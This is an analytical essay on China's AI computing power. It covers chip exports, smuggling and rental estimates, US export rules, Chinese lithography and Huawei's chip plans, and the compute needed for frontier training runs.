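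The H20 compares far better with the H100 on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, so the 1.5 million H20s have about as much memory bandwidth as 1.8 million H100s. For running models, the H20 may have been the most valuable chip China ever imported in bulk.

After Washington lifted its H20 ban in the summer of 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip itself, and sales did not resume.

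### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

The H200 was a much bigger concession because it does arithmetic as fast as an H100. McGuire dates the announcement to 8 December 2025, and the rule took effect in mid-January. To get a licence, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's note *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must have the chips tested in the United States, check who will use them, including remotely, and certify that American customers have enough supply.

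The rule also caps exports to China at half of sales to American customers. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Washington think tank IAPS, estimates that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips, and that exporting that many would raise China's total processing power by over 250 percent from its 2026 baseline. That percentage implies a baseline under 360,000 H100-equivalents, which looks like one year's expected additions rather than China's whole stock. 890,000 H200s would add about half to the 1.8 million in ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China.

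By mid-2026, none of the Nvidia H200 chips that the United States had cleared for sale to China had arrived. Spheron, a cloud-computing company, reports that the Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, and that Nvidia prepared about 82,000 chips. But the Chinese government told technology companies to pause their orders, and customs officials told import agents that the chips could not enter the country.

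In early 2026 a forecaster expected China to acquire the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips that year, or around 800,000 H100-equivalents. H200s were expected to supply about 60 percent of this compute, and Ascends from Chinese factories about 25 percent. Unless H200 deliveries began late in the year, the forecast overstated their contribution by nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents. It probably understated Huawei's contribution. It implied about 200,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese-made Ascends, while Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000, including chips with foreign memory. China may therefore have gained as much compute as the forecaster expected, but from different chips.

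Beijing's refusal of the H200 makes it harder to measure the effect of the American limits, because the refusal caused some of China's chip shortage in 2026. Beijing presumably wanted to guarantee a market for Huawei and other domestic designers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the offer of American chips does not appear to have changed China's push for self-sufficiency. The refusal hurt Chinese companies less than it might have, because they could rent better chips abroad.

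### Two ways of counting smuggled chips

Until late 2023, Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips, since they could buy the A800 and H800 legally. For 2024, ChinaTalk used a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and counted each as one H100. This probably overstates the chips' computing power a little, because CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s.

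ChinaTalk produced its estimate for 2025 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks random values from a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, many thousands of times, to show how widely the results vary. The median was initially 240,000 H100-equivalents. After American prosecutors announced a case involving the server maker Supermicro, ChinaTalk raised its lower bound on smuggling, and the median rose to 312,000. The estimate is not very firm, since one piece of news moved it by 30 percent.

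Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through the end of 2025 and a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimated the total twice, once from chips leaving the legal supply chain and once from chips reaching buyers in China, because every smuggled chip has to do both.

The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations. Epoch AI listed a dozen cases, from a student with six chips to alleged schemes involving tens of thousands, which together cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of this:

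- Prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch AI counts this as about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, though it also says that most of the front company's orders went there.
- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's own inspections found about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has proved that they went to China, so its model allows for the possibility that none did.

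Epoch AI started with the total number of chips allegedly smuggled, reduced it to account for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The last adjustment affects the estimate most. If 130,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged chips reached China, a detection rate of 25 percent implies 520,000 in all, a rate of 10 percent implies 1.3 million, and a rate of 80 percent implies only about 160,000. Epoch AI used a median detection rate of about 25 percent, based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and got a median estimate of 530,000. It is unclear whether chip smuggling is as easy to hide as tax evasion.

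The resale estimate starts from the grey market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. Reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for yearly sales per seller, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It allowed for larger sales during the H20 ban of 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that a single dealer had sold almost $400 million worth. It then raised the total to include chips that buyers smuggled in without a dealer, which gave a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

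The two medians are fairly close, but the estimates are not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both and a few cases provide evidence for both. The combined median of 660,000 is above 615,000, the midpoint of the two medians, even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the lower estimate, the one for diversion. This is because Epoch AI averaged random draws from two distributions with long upper tails, which raises the median and narrows the range.

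ChinaTalk and Epoch AI disagree more about which chips were smuggled than about how many. Epoch AI thinks that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, which does arithmetic about two and a half times as fast as the H100. Using Epoch AI's median estimate in ChinaTalk's count would raise the total to just over 3 million.

Later evidence points to the upper part of the range. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, which tracks where AI chips end up, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), also from SemiAnalysis, notes that this excludes the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s, or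 nearly 2 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all Blackwells. These figures date from late 2026, so they may include most of another year of smuggling. *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), a podcast interview with a journalist at The Information, discusses a $7.5 billion gap in the chips Megaspeed and related companies handled, which suggests that other intermediaries were involved.

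Smuggled chips may also deliver less computing power than they are rated for. Nvidia does not service them, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

### Foreign parts in Chinese chips

ChinaTalk's count of 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese companies covers chips that those companies designed, but many of the chips contain foreign parts. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 of the H100-equivalents. The count includes 600,000 910Bs, with one logic die each, and 650,000 910Cs, with two each, which together needed 1.9 million dies. Huawei obtained more than two million dies from TSMC through a shell company.

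TSMC could therefore have made nearly all of these dies, although SMIC made some. In that extreme case, Chinese factories supplied only about 200,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of the 2.8 million total, even if every other Chinese designer used only Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's count is rather strong evidence that a country can build up compute for years while making little of it itself, but we can infer little from it about how much Chinese factories can make.

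The HBM in these chips was also foreign. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 forum post, says all the dies and memory for the 910C were imported and estimates that Huawei had parts for 1.1 million of them. By ChinaTalk's count, Huawei had made about 650,000, and Epoch AI expects 430,000 more in 2026, which would nearly use up that stock. The 910C sold out in August 2026, which is consistent with the stock running low, though strong demand could also explain it.

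Huawei will find it hard to rebuild either stock. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on their customers. Morrison Foerster explains that a factory must now presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. The November 2026 rule left designers in certain countries fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

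Huawei could also smuggle high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the effect would be limited. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable HBM in 2028 as Chinese producers supplied to it, its compute output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, because each Huawei chip does much less computing with its memory.

### Rented chips

Renting is the largest channel in ChinaTalk's count, but the estimate for it is also the weakest. Renting was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes both opinions.

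Some of the deals are public:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026).
- Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, as the Carnegie Endowment also reports.
- ByteDance got access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary, which provided 73 percent of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, the British company renting them out. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, found that Nscale's filings for an American share listing didn't mention ByteDance directly.

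These three deals come to about 48,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of one million. Most of the rest comes from much larger projects in Southeast Asia, whose size ChinaTalk estimates in wide ranges. The most important is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk added ranges for data centres in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered deals. It asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none gave an answer.

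In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) projects that China will own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States in 2026. At that ratio, renting 3 percent of American compute would increase China's by 60 percent. An error of one or two percentage points in the estimated rented share, which outsiders could hardly notice, would therefore change the estimate of China's total compute by more than all its legal imports add.

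Chinese companies can probably use rented chips in distant data centres for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the communication delay. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the building, and the developers only need to send the training data and collect the finished model. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A commenter on the ChinaTalk article suggests that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle than the delay.

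Rented chips differ from purchased ones because another government can cut off access to them. A company keeps an H20 it bought in 2024 regardless of what Washington decides later, but it can lose access to a rented B200 when the contract ends or the law changes.

### The November 2026 rule on renting

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. The rule covers those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It therefore treats ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary as Chinese.

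The threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, summed over all the chips that serve such customers. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or a little over 300 B200s. All three deals above are well over it. INF Tech's is about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's is more than forty times.

Morrison Foerster point out that the limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers" that share work as one system. A Chinese company could perhaps stay below it by renting 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. This would help somewhat with running models but little with training a large one, because the chips used for training must communicate constantly.

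The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence to start renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

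Two features could soften the rule's effect. The bureau will decide applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal, so the effect will depend heavily on how many it grants. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online service shows its users. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems. The same chips can also train language models, so a data centre relying on the exemption would have to know what its customer is running.

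The rule also targets smuggling. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the bureau considers likely transit points. They are exempt if the recipient belongs to an American company and they report the sale. Oracle could still bring chips into Malaysia under this exception, but it would need a licence to rent more than the threshold to ByteDance.

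If the rule ended renting altogether, ChinaTalk's total would fall by 36 percent, to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Chips from Chinese companies would then make up half of the compute, up from a third. With the TSMC dies gone, more of any growth would have to come from Chinese factories, so the limits on chipmaking tools would matter more.

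## How long a manufacturing limit can last

A country that cannot buy chipmaking tools has a strong reason to build its own. Critics argue that the controls will backfire, holding China back for a few years and then leaving it with a chip industry that no foreign government can influence. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) makes this case at length and calls the October 2022 rule "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers. Whether they are right depends on what China would have done anyway, how much the controls changed what Chinese companies spent and bought, and whether the gap in output is closing.

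### What the controls changed

The Chinese government has funded a domestic chip industry since 2014. A commentary from the Asia Society puts the spending in the hundreds of billions of dollars, with billions lost to waste and fraud.

Chinese chipmakers were much less keen to use domestic machines, because inferior ones meant fewer working chips. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) cites a Chinese executive who said in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to switch on a homegrown lithography machine in its factory. The controls forced some companies to turn to Chinese equipment. The memory maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers until Washington cut it off in 2022. It is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in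 2–5 Years* (2026). Chinese toolmakers can now also improve their products at CXMT, which lost access to American tools in January 2025.

Chinese spending on chip equipment also rose, by more than 53 percent in early 2025, while overall chip investment dipped, according to The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication. Goldman Sachs expects equipment spending to grow from $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028. These totals include imported machines, and some of the buying is probably stockpiling by companies that fear further restrictions. But Chinese toolmakers are growing. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) reports that three of them now rank among the world's twenty largest. American Affairs expects that by 2028 a new Chinese factory will be able to run with half of its tools made in China, which it says would have been inconceivable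 before the controls.

The controls probably brought self-sufficiency closer by giving Chinese toolmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. But they also lowered China's output in the meantime, so they did not necessarily backfire. If they cut output to a tenth of what it would have been but raised its growth from 50 to 80 percent a year, China would need almost 13 years to get back to where it would have been without them. If growth rose to 100 percent, it would need eight. These numbers are only illustrative, but a modest acceleration takes a long time to make up for a large initial loss.

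The Asia Society commentary argues that the loss came at a critical time, when AI was growing very fast. It cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm-class process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told The Cipher Brief that keeping China dependent forever was never realistic and that the controls gain time. On that view, Chinese self-sufficiency in the 2030s would not mean the controls had failed.

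A chip factory needs every kind of tool, since every wafer has to go through every step. Chinese companies have done well in etching, deposition and cleaning, but they remain far behind in lithography.

### Imported DUV machines

SMIC's advanced production still depends on Dutch machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines that China bought from ASML and stockpiled before restrictions took effect. By Low and colleagues' count, China imported about 180 DUV machines of all types between 2021 and 2024. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough DUV machines to make about 70,000 advanced wafers a month.

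More multipatterning on these machines can still improve the chips, but progress is slow and it reduces output. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to raise transistor density by only about 20 percent. TSMC is also moving to denser processes, so Epoch AI expects it to keep a roughly twofold lead through 2030.

Chipmaking machines need spare parts, software and regular adjustment. Under the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, ASML could no longer supply or maintain machines in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the company could lose as much as $9 billion in sales. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits* reports that the Dutch government was resisting the bill in late November. YMTC has kept operating without American servicing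 since 2022, but it is unclear how long SMIC's lithography machines would stay accurate without ASML's help.

In *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, Chiu (2026) argues that foreign servicing also speeds up the development of Chinese lithography machines. A ban on servicing would end that help, but it would also give Chinese chipmakers a far stronger reason to buy the domestic machines.

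### Chinese lithography machines

In July 2026, the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna began producing China's first immersion DUV machines, the type SMIC uses for 7 nm chips. Immersion machines sharpen the image with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered its first five for testing on 28 nm production. The company plans to build about 20 in 2027, while ASML makes about 130 a year (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). A source told Reuters that the Chinese machine needs further testing and remains far from matching ASML's.

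The investment bank UBS, which TrendForce cites, expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines within two to five years. Low and colleagues expect Chinese machines capable of 7 nm to enter large-scale commercial use only around 2035. The two forecasts are compatible because a factory could use hundreds of Chinese machines for 28 nm chips, or for the less demanding layers of a 7 nm chip, and still need ASML machines for that chip's finest layers.

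EUV is much further off. China completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025 that can generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip as of the latest reports. According to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the official target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source with 90 percent Chinese parts (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). ASML's machines had about 250 watts when they entered volume production, so a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose each wafer with the same light-sensitive coating.

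Low and colleagues base their EUV forecast on ASML's own history. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, and chipmakers began commercial production with EUV in 2019. Adding a gap of 12 to 14 years to China's 2025 prototype gives 2037 to 2039. This is a single precedent, and China has several advantages that ASML lacked:

- It knows which approach worked. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin.
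- It has hired former ASML engineers and bought ASML parts second-hand.
- Its engineers can use AI for simulation and software, and ASML's history offers no guide to how much time this will save.

But ASML could rely on suppliers that already led the world in optics and lasers, and on TSMC to help with testing. China also lacks other parts of the process. American Affairs finds no Chinese supplier with a proven machine for writing the most advanced EUV masks, and Chinese companies have barely begun work on the light-sensitive coatings.

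Most outside experts expect China to need many years to build a working EUV machine. UBS considers one unlikely within ten years, and *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports similar doubts among South Korean specialists. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the restrictions are pointless. According to a more optimistic analysis in American Affairs, a working machine could come before 2030. Its most hopeful scenario relies on unverified accounts that the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier has had a prototype for a year and is building a production process around it.

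### Larger packages

Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with each generation, from the Ascend 950 in 2026 to the 960 in 2027 and the 970 in 2028. Improvements in SMIC's manufacturing process can't provide most of this fourfold gain, because the 950 and 960 use the same process and the 970 probably gets only the 20 percent improvement from SMIC's N+4 process. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei will have to use larger dies, put more dies in each package, or both.

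Putting more silicon in each chip makes it faster but may add little to Huawei's total compute. If the Ascend 960 is twice as fast because it has twice as much silicon, Huawei gets half as many chips from each wafer, and the compute per wafer stays the same. Compute per wafer falls if the larger dies or packages reduce the share of working chips. A better circuit design can raise it, but Huawei has not shown how much of the planned gain would come from design.

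Nvidia is also making its packages larger and putting denser dies in them. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Ascend 970 to nearly match the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, which came out four years earlier.

### Stacked logic

In the long term, Huawei plans to stack two layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. The transistors stay the same size, but two layers can hold almost twice as many in the same area. Some signals also travel a short distance between layers instead of a long way across the chip, which saves time and energy. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process with 5 nm-class layers by 2031.

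Huawei is trying the method on phone processors first. It reports that its 2026 Kirin, which folds only part of the chip, has 54 percent more transistors per unit of area. The company also advertises 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher clock speed, but Epoch AI points out that these apply to different settings, so a phone gets one or the other.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone processors because they give off more heat and a smaller share of their dies work. A phone processor gives off perhaps 10 watts of heat and an AI chip gives off hundreds, and heat from the lower layer has to escape through the upper one or the package. At a defect density that leaves 70 percent of phone dies and 12 percent of 800 mm² AI dies working, about half of two-die phone stacks have two good dies, compared with little more than 1 percent of AI stacks.

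That last figure assumes that the factory joins the dies without testing them first, as it must when it bonds two whole wafers. Other machines select tested dies and bond them one at a time, which is slower but avoids pairing a good die with a bad one. Each stack still uses two good dies, so stacking raises a chip's performance but doesn't add much to the compute from each wafer.

Export controls leave this route fairly open. Epoch AI finds that China can still import most of the machines for bonding, aligning and polishing the layers. Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. The restricted machines matter more for raising yields and for adding a third layer.

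Huawei does not plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman chips in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. With two layers, Feynman would have nearly four times as many transistors per area as an Ascend on N+4.

### Linking thousands of chips

Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950s. Nvidia connects 72 chips in a rack at full speed and uses a slower network between racks. At 4-bit precision the SuperPoD has about the same peak arithmetic rate as 470 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which fill six or seven racks.

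Splitting a job among 8,192 chips instead of 470 gives each chip less to calculate before it has to exchange results with the others. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't build a network like that for thousands of chips, so it connects them in levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Data travels quickly between neighbouring chips, but data between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Huawei advertises that each chip can send and receive about 1 terabyte a second, but data can reach a distant chip more slowly than that. Huawei has not published the figures needed to determine how well chips communicate across the whole system.

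This design suits many recent language models, which consist of hundreds of smaller networks called "experts". Only a few experts process each piece of text. Developers can spread the experts over many chips, so that each chip has less to store and calculate. The chips exchange mostly tiny messages, so a link's maximum speed matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive them.

A system with more chips also needs more switches and optical links, which use electricity and break down. Suppose each chip, with its share of the network, fails once every five years on average. A system of 8,192 chips would have a failure about every five hours, and a system of 470 about every four days. Each failure can interrupt a training run, although good software limits the loss. China has plenty of electricity, so it can supply the extra power more easily than many countries.

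Huawei can link its chips into large systems called SuperPoDs, but the number of chips it makes still limits how many it can build. All the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill only about 130 SuperPoDs.

### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

Epoch AI projects that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its compute output would stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

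| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output with Chinese HBM (H100-equivalents) | about 120,000 | just under 1 million |
| Nvidia's output (H100-equivalents) | 23 million | nearly 100 million |
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's lead in total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Nvidia's lead in total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

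The projection assumes that CXMT will increase the number of wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese designers compete for it, and that Nvidia takes 44 percent of the world's HBM in 2028. CXMT may not have reached volume production by late 2026, so the Chinese figures could be too high.

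In 2026, memory accounts for most of Nvidia's lead in total compute. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia, it would produce more than a third as much compute. By 2028, CXMT will have expanded its memory production, but Nvidia will have moved to faster chips while Huawei is still using SMIC's 7 nm-class process. Even with as much memory as Nvidia, Huawei would then produce only a ninth as much compute. The main constraint therefore shifts from memory supply to the performance of each chip. Huawei could use less memory with each logic die, but it would then need more dies from SMIC.

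The 2028 figures depend on a chip that Nvidia has not finished designing. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra will have 256 gigabytes of memory, but earlier reports said about 1,000. If the chip has about 1,000 gigabytes and the same arithmetic rate, Nvidia would get about a quarter as much compute from each gigabyte, and its total lead would shrink to roughly 25 times.

Epoch AI made a rougher and deliberately optimistic estimate for 2030. It assumed that China would process 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in some forecasts, and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028.

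That estimate considers memory only, and SMIC might not be able to supply enough logic chips. At 0.2 defects per cm², a wafer of Ascend 950s yields about 16 H100-equivalents. At that rate, Huawei would need 62,000 to 94,000 advanced wafers a month. That is about as many as SMIC's advanced lines were expected to process in 2026, and possibly considerably more. Denser processes and better designs would reduce the number of wafers needed. Even so, lithography machines could again become the main limit by 2030, and would then restrict the number of chips as well as their speed.

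### Fast growth with a wide gap

SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 34 percent higher than a year earlier, and its factories ran at 97.3 percent of capacity, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). But this growth is weak evidence about AI chips, because most of SMIC's capacity appears to be for less advanced chips. Its total capacity is equivalent to about 500,000 300 mm wafers a month. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 advanced wafers a month is right, only about 12 percent of that capacity is advanced. Consumer electronics brought in the largest share of wafer revenue, at 41 percent.

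*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, provides more direct evidence. CXMT began mass-producing its fifth generation of DRAM in September, and analysts cited by Epoch AI expect it to triple its DRAM capacity by 2030. The chip designer MetaX has been mass-producing an AI chip made entirely with Chinese processes since May. Huawei's shipments of Ascend chips are on course to nearly double in 2026. China's chip exports doubled to $216 billion in the first seven months of the year, although the worldwide memory shortage had raised prices.

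Huawei has also brought forward one version of the Ascend 960 by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, based on the speeds of Rubin and the Ascend 950. Rubin's lead over the 960 would be just under nine times. But the earlier date does not give Huawei any more memory or wafers.

Even then, the relative gap would be wider than in 2026. Huawei would have doubled the speed of its best chip in about a year, but Nvidia's Rubin is 2.6 times as fast as its B300, so Nvidia's lead would grow from just under seven times to just under nine.

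If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would grow about eightfold from 2026 to 2028 while Nvidia's grew about fourfold, so the relative gap would halve. The absolute gap would still grow from 23 million H100-equivalents a year to almost 100 million. If we include chips with stockpiled, smuggled or slower memory, Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 4 percent of Nvidia's. Unless Huawei replaces those memory sources, that percentage will fall even as CXMT expands.

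The relative gap matters most in a race to build the best AI model, because the leader keeps raising the amount of compute needed to compete. For a task that needs a fixed amount, such as a particular weapons simulation, China's absolute output matters more, which is likely to keep rising.

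## How much computing power a frontier training run needs

A country with less compute than its rivals can still train a leading AI model if one developer can gather enough chips for a single large run. Two formulas give the number of chips needed, and scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much worse the model would be with fewer.

### Two formulas

Developers estimate the arithmetic in a training run from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

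training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The model does one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, to predict each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For mixture-of-experts models, this formula counts only the parameters activated for each token. The formula covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

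On the supply side,

available compute = chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so they run below their peak rate. The share of the peak rate they achieve in practice is called utilisation. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s, each with a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Together, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With only 10,000 H100s, the developer would need 900 days to do the same amount of computation, or could do a tenth as much in 90 days.

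Utilisation depends on memory and on the links between chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilisation of only 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on the H800, which has slower links, and at most 20 percent for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. At 20 percent, the 100,000 chips in the example would deliver half as much compute.

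A 900-day run makes little sense, because methods improve while it is under way. Suppose better methods triple the value of each FLOP every year, and the model has to be ready by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older methods. The effective compute of a run lasting T years is then proportional to T × 3^(−T), which peaks at about 11 months. A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by starting later. Epoch AI used a fuller model that also includes cheaper hardware and growing budgets. It found that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs may stop getting longer around 2027. Further growth would then have to come from more chips or faster ones, which are harder for a country under export controls to get than it is to run existing chips for longer.

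### The largest runs so far

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The figure comes from Epoch AI's database, which Our World in Data charted in December. The seven largest runs in the database were all by American companies.

| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation |
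|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 9.4 × 10^26 | 272 days |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5 × 10^26 | 145 days |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3 days |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 3.0 × 10^24 | 21 hours |

The figures for Grok 4 and Doubao-pro are estimates by Epoch AI, which sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores when the developer discloses too little. The last two figures are calculated with the formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, gives 49 billion activated parameters and 33 trillion tokens, and *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion and 15.5 trillion. These two figures cover only pre-training, so they somewhat understate the total training compute.

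On these numbers, OpenAI used almost 100 times as much compute for GPT-6 Astra as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and the largest Chinese run is probably smaller. Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, activates 104 billion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. If it was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, its pre-training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1/45 of GPT-6 Astra's total.

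Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Training compute for the broader group of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010.

Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs appears to have slowed recently. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is less than twice that of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But the database has no compute figure for about half of its notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, so it could be missing a larger run.

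### What a tenth of the compute costs

In pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and the loss measures how wrong its predictions are on average. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. The best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, has the form

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

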